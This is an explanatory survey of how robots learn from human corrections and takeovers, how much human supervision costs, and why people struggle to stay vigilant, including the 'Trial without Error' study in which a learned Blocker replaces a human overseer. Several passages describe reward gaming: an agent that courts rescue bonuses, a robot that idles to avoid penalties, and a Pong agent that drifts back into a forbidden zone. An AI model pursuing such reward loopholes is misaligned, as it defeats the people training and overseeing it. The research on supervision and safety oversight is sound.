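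Most of the tests used programs as teachers. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 directional corrections cut the agent's training by about a third, and it took five times as many "good" and "bad" labels to do the same. The same number of demonstrations worked about as well as the corrections. When a four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal, 350 to 500 corrections were enough. It took almost ten times as many "good" and "bad" labels, but only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions. Demonstrations probably did so well there because simply heading for the goal usually works.

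The researchers then gave 500 corrections themselves, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". This took less than 40 minutes, about five seconds per correction. The resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. This shows the method is practical for its developers, but they didn't compare it with other kinds of human teaching.

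Directional corrections work best for small adjustments. Rotating the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees in simulation cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In a very different building with narrow corridors and doorways, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. Corrections lowered this to 65% when the method could change the robot's direction by at most 60 degrees, and to 61% when it could turn the robot right around.

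## What can an agent learn when a person takes over?

In intervention learning, a teacher watches the agent work and takes over when something goes wrong. As with DAgger, the corrections cover situations that recorded demonstrations miss, but here the teacher controls the agent directly and can often stop a mistake before it does damage.

A recording of a takeover shows how the agent was driving beforehand, when the teacher stepped in and how the teacher then drove. Methods differ in which of these they learn from. The best choice depends on how well people time their takeovers and how well they drive, which researchers have mostly assumed rather than measured.

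### Copying the rescue

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for Human-Gated DAgger, treats a takeover as a demonstration. It is "human-gated" because the teacher decides who is in control. The agent first learns to imitate ordinary demonstrations, then drives until the teacher takes over. The computer records states and actions only while the teacher is driving and adds them to the demonstrations. The agent then retrains on all of them. For each recorded state s and human action a, training raises log π(a|s), the log probability that the policy gives to that action.

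When the original DAgger shares control between the learner and the teacher, it switches between them at random. Kelly and colleagues argue that drivers experience this constant switching as a lag in the steering and start to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, a teacher who takes over keeps control until they choose to give it back.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the policies started from 10,000 labels by a human driver, then got about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds, as the agent took over more of the driving. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision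 and left the road six times. The researchers admit that this was too little driving for firm conclusions.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate where the agent was unsafe. They recorded how much the policy's several neural networks disagreed each time the driver stepped in, then averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in a state where disagreement was above the threshold. The moment of a takeover is therefore informative, but HG-DAgger's training rule doesn't use it.

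### Blaming the move before the takeover

An agent that copies a person's rescue can learn the wrong behaviour. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a crash may prevent it, but a good driver would not have needed to brake so hard. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the takeover as a reward signal. The last action before a takeover gets −1, every other action gets 0, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the discounted total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a wrong turn two actions before that last one has a return of −0.81, so the agent also learns to avoid earlier actions that lead to a takeover.

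RLIF needs no programmed task reward, and the teacher can be bad at the task as long as they judge well when to step in. In one test, the teacher of a simulated walking robot was a program whose own walking scored about 20, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The agent trained with HG-DAgger scored 12, and the one trained with RLIF scored 103. When the same program took over at random moments, RLIF's agent scored 19, so nearly all the benefit came from the timing of the takeovers.

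Although that program walked badly, it timed its takeovers using good estimates of each action's long-term value. Under RLIF, a robot can also get the highest possible total, 0, by standing still, unless the teacher takes over from idle robots as well as reckless ones. A mistake that nobody notices also scores 0.

A real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres to spare while a person intervened during training. This took 20 minutes, including resets and computation, and the arm then succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. These results show that people can time their interventions well enough for RLIF to work, at least when the operator is an expert.

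### Preferring the teacher's action

A takeover also implies that the teacher preferred their own action to the agent's. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply this preference to states the agent has not reached yet. Their method, PPL, predicts where the agent would end up if it kept repeating its current action, and draws the path on the teacher's screen. If the path ends in a crash, the teacher can take over early.

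An early takeover is safer, but it means that the agent collects no data from the dangerous states. PPL fills the gap with predicted ones. For the current state and each of the next L states on the predicted path, it stores the teacher's action as better than the agent's. Training then reduces

loss = −log σ(β log π(a_teacher|s) − β log π(a_agent|s)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. PPL also clones the teacher's actual driving. With β = 1, σ gives the teacher's action's share of the two probabilities. If the policy gives that action 0.2 and its own action 0.6, the share is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. Swapping the two probabilities cuts the loss to 0.29.

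The choice of L is a compromise, because a small L misses the most dangerous states and a large one attaches the correction to states where it no longer fits. If the corridor robot is heading for the stairs, "steer left" is probably still right one square further on, but at the top step the robot may need to reverse. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the teacher, with a term for each of these errors. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, PPL learned faster than PVP, an earlier method that trains the agent to place a higher value on human actions.

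*OHP-RL* makes the comparison only in states where a takeover really happened, and adds it to reinforcement learning with a task reward. An old correction may be worse than what the robot would do by now, so the method learns how much weight to give the teacher's preference in each state. The target for this weight is

σ(Q(s, a_teacher) − Q(s, a_now)),

where Q is the agent's estimate of the return and a_now is its current choice. The weight is 0.5 if the two actions are equally good, 0.73 if the teacher's is worth 1 more, and 0.27 if it is worth 1 less.

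With OHP-RL, the robot succeeded at ringing a bell 100% of the time, pushing a ball 70% and moving a sandbag 68%, compared with 64%, 26% and 12% with HG-DAgger. When the researchers repeated the sandbag task with cruder takeovers, which moved the robot out of danger but did not help it towards the goal, OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%. The rate for SiLRI, which relies more on copying the corrections, fell from 66% to 30%. Preferences alone were not enough, as OHP-RL's success at ringing the bell dropped to 34% without reinforcement learning from the task reward.

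### Takeovers as extra practice

HIL-SERL makes fewer assumptions about what a takeover means. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat the teacher's moves as extra experience for a robot that learns from a task reward. An image classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Collecting the classifier's examples takes about five minutes, and the operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.

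After each move, the robot adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action its policy would choose there. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. This works for any move, whoever made it, so a clumsy correction can be useful without the robot having to copy it. Takeovers go into both of HIL-SERL's memories, and half of every training batch comes from each, so human moves get far more weight than their number would suggest.

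Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If operators repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task, the robot can overestimate the value of the states it was in before they took over, especially early in training.

They trained 12 policies on real robot arms, and every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test runs. For comparison, they trained imitation policies on most of the tasks with HG-DAgger, using the same number of runs and about as many takeovers:

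| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Imitation success | Imitation time per run (seconds) | HIL-SERL time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
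| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. The three shelf policies also assembled the whole shelf in all ten attempts, compared with one out of ten for imitation. HIL-SERL's robots were faster because discounting makes earlier success worth more, while imitation doesn't reward a robot for moving faster than its teacher.

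At the start of training the operator made long takeovers, which became shorter and rarer as the robot improved. In the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plot it, the share of time under human control eventually fell to zero, but under HG-DAgger it did not fall consistently. Even when the share was zero, someone had to be ready to step in until training ended. Across the ten tasks in which people made corrections, this supervision totaled 21.5 hours.

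The Jenga and pan tasks were too fast for takeovers, so their results don't show the value of corrections. Luo and colleagues tested that value by replacing the corrections with a larger set of 200 demonstrations. The pan robot still succeeded every time, but success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. The comparison with HG-DAgger is less clear because HIL-SERL also had the success classifier.

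Other groups have had less success with HIL-SERL. In the OHP-RL experiments, it reached 98% on the bell but only 36% on the ball and 16% on the sandbag. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, gave it 45 minutes to learn to route a cable around an obstacle and plug it in, and it never succeeded. It learned to fit a vent lid, but in 16% of the tests it pushed the lid through the opening, which could damage the parts. These were short training runs by researchers with a competing method, so they don't refute the original results, but they suggest that HIL-SERL performs poorly when a task has many steps and training time is short.

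Res-HIL starts from a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and leaves it unchanged. It trains a second network to add a small correction to each action, starting at zero. During a takeover, this network learns to output the difference between the teacher's action and the cloned policy's. Res-HIL also uses RLIF's idea, penalizing the last action before a takeover by 0.05, the one before it by 0.03 and the one before that by 0.018. These penalties are small compared with the reward for success, which is 10.

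Res-HIL succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time on all five tasks, and beat policies cloned from 100 demonstrations. The methods differed less in human time. Recording 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour, while Res-HIL's 20 demonstrations and 45 minutes of supervised practice would take about 57 minutes. With a third camera, though, Res-HIL matched the cloned policy's 92% success rate on the cable task after 10 minutes of practice.

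### Learning on the job

All of these robots learned in training sessions, but a robot can also learn from takeovers while it does useful work. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for this called Sirius. A person watches the robot and steps in whenever necessary, so that every job gets done. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on the data collected so far, and the robot uses it in the next round of work.

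Sirius clones both human and robot actions but weights them differently. Takeovers make up half of the total weight. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get no weight, because they were probably part of the mistake. They cover about two seconds, the reaction time of Liu and colleagues' operator. Demonstrations get a share of the weight equal to their share of the data, and other robot actions get the rest. Suppose the data are 20% demonstrations, 5% takeovers, 5% actions just before takeovers and 70% other robot actions. Each takeover action then counts ten times as much as a demonstrated one, and each ordinary robot action counts 0.43 times as much.

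Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods). After three rounds, the robot's success rate without help was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware than with the best competing methods. The share of actions taken by humans also fell from round to round.

A robot that works for months will collect more data than it can store. In one simulated task, Liu and colleagues kept 500 of more than 3,000 runs, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first. The resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on all the data, and training took half as long. Discarding runs by age or at random worked less well. A robot may therefore be able to delete most of the runs in which people rarely took over.

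However, the person still had to watch constantly, and only one operator took part in each task. Liu and colleagues measured workload only as the share of actions the operator controlled, a measure they call simplistic.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) uses a similar cycle in *π∗0.6* to improve a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The company deploys the model on a task and collects both the robot's own attempts and people's corrections. It then estimates how much better or worse each action is than the robot's usual behaviour, and trains the model with that estimate as an extra input. The model can therefore learn from both good and bad actions, and the same input can be set to request good ones when the robot is working. Robots trained this way folded laundry in real homes, assembled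 boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

### When people take over, and how well

HG-DAgger assumes that people control the agent well, and RLIF assumes that they step in at the right time. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions. Eight people with experience operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm through three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL's method. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

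To judge the takeovers, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task and used its estimates of how valuable each state and action was. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. People tended instead to step in after the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen over several steps. This makes sense, since an observer can more easily see that a robot is getting nowhere than that it has made one poor movement.

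The participants' task was to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers described it to them that way, the instructions partly explain the finding. Progress also predicts individual takeovers poorly. A rule based on it predicted 61% of takeovers in new data, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of the latest action did worse. It predicted 45% of takeovers, and 11% of its alarms were correct.

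The corrections were often poor. On average, the actions people took during takeovers implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action available, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

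These figures probably overstate how bad the corrections were. The expert policy's estimates are least reliable for actions it rarely tried, and people sometimes had a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. But a different plan is also a problem for a robot that copies the teacher, because the robot may learn parts of both plans. The robots' final policies usually chose different actions from the ones people had shown them, and these were at least as good by the expert policy's estimates.

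### A bonus for the teacher's moves

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that takeovers work best as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), adds a small bonus to the reward for every move the teacher makes. This makes the robot more likely to try similar moves, but it still evaluates them by whether they complete the task.

A simple bonus would backfire, because a robot rewarded for being rescued would learn to get into trouble. Suppose the bonus is 1, γ is 0.9, and the corridor robot turns towards the stairs just before a one-move takeover that earns no other reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would assign a value of 1 to the teacher's move and 0.9 to the wrong turn before it, so the robot would learn to make that turn.

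Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates. The task estimate ignores the bonus and moves towards

r + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The optimistic estimate includes the bonus for the current move, but uses the task estimate for everything that follows:

r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The policy maximises the optimistic estimate. In the example, that makes the teacher's move worth 1 and the wrong turn worth 0, so the bonus can't spread to the mistake. In a simulated test, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single estimate got worse as the bonus grew. The bonus also has less influence as takeovers make up less of the robot's experience.

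Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed the fewest takeovers. HIL-SERL's method and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. On a real robot arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Effort means the share of steps under human control and excludes time spent watching.

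The most informative comparison used two-armed robots with a pretrained vision-language-action model. The competing method was Q-OIL without the bonus, so any systematic difference should come from the bonus:

| Task | Measure | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Full completion | 0% | 50% |
| | Steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | Full completion | 30% | 70% |
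| | Steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods learned to pick up the bottle, but only Q-OIL learned to stretch the pocket and put the bottle in. The difference over 30 test runs is too large to be luck in the testing, though repeating the training might have given a different result. The coffee result is weaker, since seven successes out of ten against three could easily be chance.

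Q-OIL still copies the teacher through a cloning term with a small weight. In simulation it also did well without this term, which mainly made learning faster and steadier on the longer task. Iavorskaia and colleagues found copying far more important in Res-HIL. Without it, success on an easy peg task fell from 100% to 20%, while removing the penalties for the actions before a takeover only lowered it to 92%. These results are compatible because Q-OIL's bonus already pulls the robot towards the teacher's moves, while Res-HIL has little else that does so. A peg task also leaves less room for the teacher and robot to have different plans.

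Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that eight people in simulated tasks are a small sample, and that all the tasks took place on a tabletop. The participants were also experienced operators, and beginners might correct the robot even less well or give up on it sooner.

### Testing on simulated teachers

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers usually develop these methods with simulated teachers, programs that decide when to take over and what to do. The choice of teacher can determine which method performs best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods using three simulated teachers. HG-DAgger did relatively well with a teacher that reacted to single bad actions, and HIL-SERL's method did relatively well with one that stepped in at random. The ranking of all six methods matched the one obtained with real people only when the teacher reacted to poor progress and then acted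 like a half-trained robot.

The perfect match is limited evidence because two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL, the real ranking came from four people, and the researchers had fitted the simulated teacher to human data from similar tasks. That teacher may not match people on a different robot. The disagreement between the three simulated teachers is the stronger result, because a method that wins with one of them may not win with people.

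RLIF is the clearest case, because its best simulated results came from a teacher that reacted to single bad actions, and the eight participants did not behave that way. Those results show how much an agent could learn from well-timed takeovers, but trials with people are better evidence of what it will learn in practice. These trials have had mixed results. Training with one expert operator in 2023 was almost perfectly successful, while training with four people in 2026 did not succeed within a short limit.

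Results also depend on the quality of the simulated corrections. With a flawless teacher, most of the methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL took the lead as the teacher got worse, and its lead was largest with the weakest teacher. A test with a flawless teacher can therefore hide the differences that matter most with real people. Many simulated teachers are also perfectly attentive, so tests with them can't show what an agent learns when a person looks away and misses a mistake.

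## How much human time does constant supervision take?

A human teacher has to be present for every hour of supervision, whereas a simulated teacher can watch an agent for weeks with almost no human time. Most papers count only part of the human teacher's work.

### Watching, acting and resetting

Human burden has four main parts: the time the teacher spends watching, the number of inputs the teacher gives (such as button presses or takeovers), the effort each input takes, and the work of resetting the task between attempts, repairing damage and correcting bad labels.

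Suppose a person watches the corridor robot for an hour and takes over three times, for 20 seconds each. They spend another ten minutes carrying it back to the start between runs. They control the robot for only one of the 70 minutes they work.

Robot-learning papers often report only the one minute. *I3L* (2026), on mobile robots with arms, gives explicit formulas. Let hₜ be 1 if the person is in control in frame t of a recording, and 0 otherwise. Then

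number of takeovers = h₀ + Σ(1 − hₜ₋₁)hₜ

intervention fraction = Σhₜ / M

takeover duration = Σhₜ / f,

where M is the number of annotated frames and f is the number of frames per second. The term (1 − hₜ₋₁)hₜ equals 1 only in a frame where a takeover begins. For the hour in the corridor, the results are 3 takeovers, 1.7% and 60 seconds. All three would be the same if the person had been free to leave the room for the other 59 minutes. They measure how much the robot relies on corrections, which is useful to know, but they don't measure working time.

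Supervisors spend a lot of time watching even when they take over often. In the user study in *MILE* (2025), people controlled a real robot about 30% to 40% of the time. They had to watch it the rest of the time because they could take over at any moment.

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates "passive" monitoring from "active" operation and aims to reduce only the second. A person demonstrates a task once. A program then adapts that demonstration to new object positions and supplies most of the remaining demonstrations and corrections. The person steps in only when the robot is about to fail. The share of actions that came from a person was nine- to tenfold lower than in three standard methods, including HG-DAgger and Sirius, with similar success rates, but someone still had to monitor the robot throughout.

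A method can also reduce the time a person spends watching without reducing the number of inputs they give. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) used a driving simulator to compare PVP, in which the expert decides when to get involved, with a method in which the agent decides. Both needed a similar number of expert demonstrations, but the agent-led method involved the expert in far fewer steps.

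### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

Researchers usually measure effort by asking people to fill in the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. According to NASA, Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center developed the questionnaire in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and a high performance rating means the task went badly.

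In the original version, people also compare all 15 pairs of these six items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it, divided by 15. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), researchers often skip this step to save time, and some studies found that the weights hardly change the results. Without the weights, the score is a plain average of the six items, called the "raw" TLX.

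The choice can matter for a job that consists mostly of watching. Here are some made-up answers from a robot's supervisor:

| Item | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | 20 | 2 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 3 |

The raw score is 40 and the weighted score is 51. The raw score is lower because it gives physical demand a sixth of the weight, even though this supervisor thought it was irrelevant.

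Workload scores from the NASA Task Load Index (TLX) are often impossible to compare across papers. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) added up six ratings on 21-point scales and reported a total of 76.9 for stacking a tower by remote control, while *DexDirect* (2026) reports 2.01 for its own method of demonstration. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) also rates the questionnaire at only 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing such scales.

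The score also leaves out duration, which is a more basic limitation. Someone who gives the same ratings after twenty minutes and after an eight-hour shift gets the same score for both.

### Feedback, demonstration and intervention compared

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of teaching with 144 online participants. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning images. In the landing task, each person flew the craft, gave recorded landings a thumbs up or down, picked the better of two recordings, and marked the best part of a recording.

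Marking the best part took the longest, and people rated it the most mentally demanding and the most frustrating. Demonstration was their favourite, although it required the most inputs. Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slow reactions suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. Participants reacted more slowly when flying than when giving a thumbs up or down, so demonstration may have used more attention than they noticed. In *User perception of Teachable Robots*, Tarakli and Di Nuovo asked 138 people about evaluative feedback and choosing between options, and found that people considered the two equally user-friendly.

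Koppol and colleagues did not test live intervention, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared it with demonstration in a simulator where five drones defend an airport against an intruder. Eleven people first controlled all five drones for 30 to 40 episodes. They then watched trained agents fly the drones for another 30 to 40 episodes and intervened when necessary. They rated intervention significantly better than demonstration on every item of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire except physical demand.

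This comparison favours intervention because everyone demonstrated first, so they had more practice by the time they intervened, and because the agents they corrected could already do the job. New agents that learned from the corrected episodes reached 80% success within 1,000 episodes, while agents that learned alone needed 5,000 or more. But the 1,000 episodes don't include the training of the agents that people corrected. The study shows that helping a competent agent is easier than doing its job, but this is little evidence about the early stages of teaching, when the agent fails constantly.

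The Easy-IIL experiments give a better idea of how workload changes when a person has less to do but still has to watch. Ten people rated the two simulated tasks, and five of them also rated the two real ones. These are their raw TLX scores, with the best of the standard methods for comparison:

| Task | Standard method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a basketball in a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
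| Put a chicken leg in a saucepan and cover it (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hang up a cup (real) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker and close it (real) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

Workload scores fell by slightly more than half, while the share of human actions fell by about nine-tenths, so a tenfold reduction in interventions did not reduce reported workload tenfold. The study can't show how much of the remaining workload came from watching, because people rated the whole process at once and ratings need not fall in proportion to how often people act.

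Smith, Sun and colleagues (*BlenDAgger*, 2026) found an even weaker link between intervention time and workload. In their method, the robot keeps partial control during a takeover, blending its own plan with the person's commands. Fourteen novices tried both this method and HG-DAgger on real robots. With shared control they finished faster and spent fewer steps intervening, but the workload results were inconclusive. With so few participants, there could still have been a modest difference.

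The controls also affect the ratings. In the DexDirect experiments, people who guided a robot arm by hand reported a workload of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two systems that tracked their movements from a distance. The agent's behaviour matters too. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), the paper that introduced PVP, lists jittery movements and surprises that require an instant reaction as typical sources of stress for teachers. A supervisor may therefore find one sudden swerve harder to handle than several predictable corrections.

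### Blocking every catastrophe in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a very strict form of supervision, in which a person tries to prevent every catastrophe from the start of training. The paper defines a catastrophic action as one the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The Future of Humanity Institute, which supported the work, compares the overseer to the safety driver in a self-driving car.

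The method has three stages:

1. The agent proposes each action before taking it. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The Blocker replaces the person and keeps watching the agent for as long as it runs.

The first stage lasted about 4.5 hours per game. Two of the researchers watched, and they slowed the games down so that they could react in time. The third stage ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to be very cautious so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting that it would also block some safe actions.

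Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each game:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision |

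Agents with no supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

The forbidden outcomes were easier to prevent than many real accidents, because one safe action at the last moment was enough. The overseer had to recognise the danger but did not need to be good at the game. By contrast, a player about to lose a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

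Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in many different ways, and some deaths earned extra points. An early Blocker worked well at first, but after about 16 million frames the agent reached situations that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. The researchers then spent 20 minutes, a tiny part of the total human time, correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labels. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

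Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising the agent without blocking it. Catastrophes became rarer but did not stop, even when the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. In Pong, the agent would learn to avoid the forbidden zone, stop seeing examples of it, forget the penalty and enter the zone again. A skilled Pong agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games. Attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its random choices. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need a supervisor even after it has mastered the task.

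The Blocker for Pong also worked without retraining on agents with different designs. It stopped every catastrophe, even by an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. When a classifier is this reliable, developers can spread the initial hours of human work over many agents.

### What each example costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

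C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The total was low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone most of the time, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

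0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or 111 days.

That is 111 days without a break, or about 67 weeks at 40 hours a week, to teach a program to recognise one part of the screen.

A safer agent takes more human time to supervise. The overseer saw a new example every 133 seconds with the untrained agent, but would wait 22 hours for each one with the careful agent. Faster learning can make this worse, because the agent stops making the mistakes needed to train the Blocker. The overseer still can't safely stop watching, since the remaining mistakes may be unacceptable.

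The paradox arises only if the aim is to replace the person with a classifier. If a person watches all of the training, the time needed is t times the total number of observations, however many are dangerous. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the paper, estimates this at 125 hours for Space Invaders. Labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, and the agent trained on 5 million. At that rate, viewing all of them would take 500 hours, so the estimate presumably assumes that the overseer would look at only every fourth frame.

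In their 2017 paper, Saunders and colleagues also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years without a break to watch them all. They suggest having agents deliberately look for catastrophes, perhaps in a simulator, which would lower ρ and give the Blocker its examples sooner.

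### Supervising around the clock

Training eventually ends, but an agent in continuous operation needs supervision for as long as it runs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch takes

168 / 40 = 4.2 people

who each work 40 hours. This leaves out holidays, illness and breaks. If each person is away for six weeks of the year, the number rises to 4.7. If they also need an hour's break in every eight-hour shift, it is 5.4.

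These numbers don't fall as the agent improves. Suppose a robot chooses one action per second and attempts something dangerous once in 100,000 actions, like the careful Pong agent. The person on duty would have to step in about once every 28 hours, or six times a week, perhaps for only a few seconds each time. The intervention fraction would be close to zero, but the employer would still be paying four or five full-time supervisors, who might also find it hard to stay alert.

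Replacing human supervisors with an imperfect classifier would save nearly all of that time, but its errors would add up. At the death rate that Saunders and colleagues reached in Road Runner, a robot acting once per second would cause eight or nine catastrophes a day.

### What faster learning has changed

The estimates from 2017 assume that an agent starts from nothing and needs millions of observations. Many robots now learn from far less. Zhang and colleagues trained their main policies on 30 runs per task. Smith and colleagues used 45 demonstrations and five rounds of 15 supervised episodes for each real task, and HIL-SERL's robots trained for between one and six hours. One person can watch all of that, so constant supervision during training is now possible for tasks like these.

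Even when an agent learns faster, its supervisor still needs time to process each observation, and Saunders and colleagues put the minimum at 0.1 seconds. Rare failures also remain hard to detect. If a robot succeeds in 100 tests out of 100, as HIL-SERL's did, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at a 95% confidence level. A robot that makes two-minute docking runs around the clock completes 720 a day, so it could still fail about 21 times a day.

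The agent would have to complete about 300,000 runs without failing to show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once in 100,000 runs. That would take 417 days, and someone would have to watch every run if any failure could be dangerous.

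## Why can a person not keep watching?

Supervisors working in shifts can cover every hour of the week, but this only helps if the person on duty notices a failure when it happens. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines. They call the ability to watch for rare but important signals *vigilance*, and its decline during a long watch the *vigilance decrement*.

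### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth began studying the radar operators in 1943 and built a simple test to reproduce their job. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a 6-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it.

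Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Shalev reports that the break restored performance completely. Other observers also had to wait for a telephone message encouraging them to try harder. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the call came after an hour. Telling people to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference.

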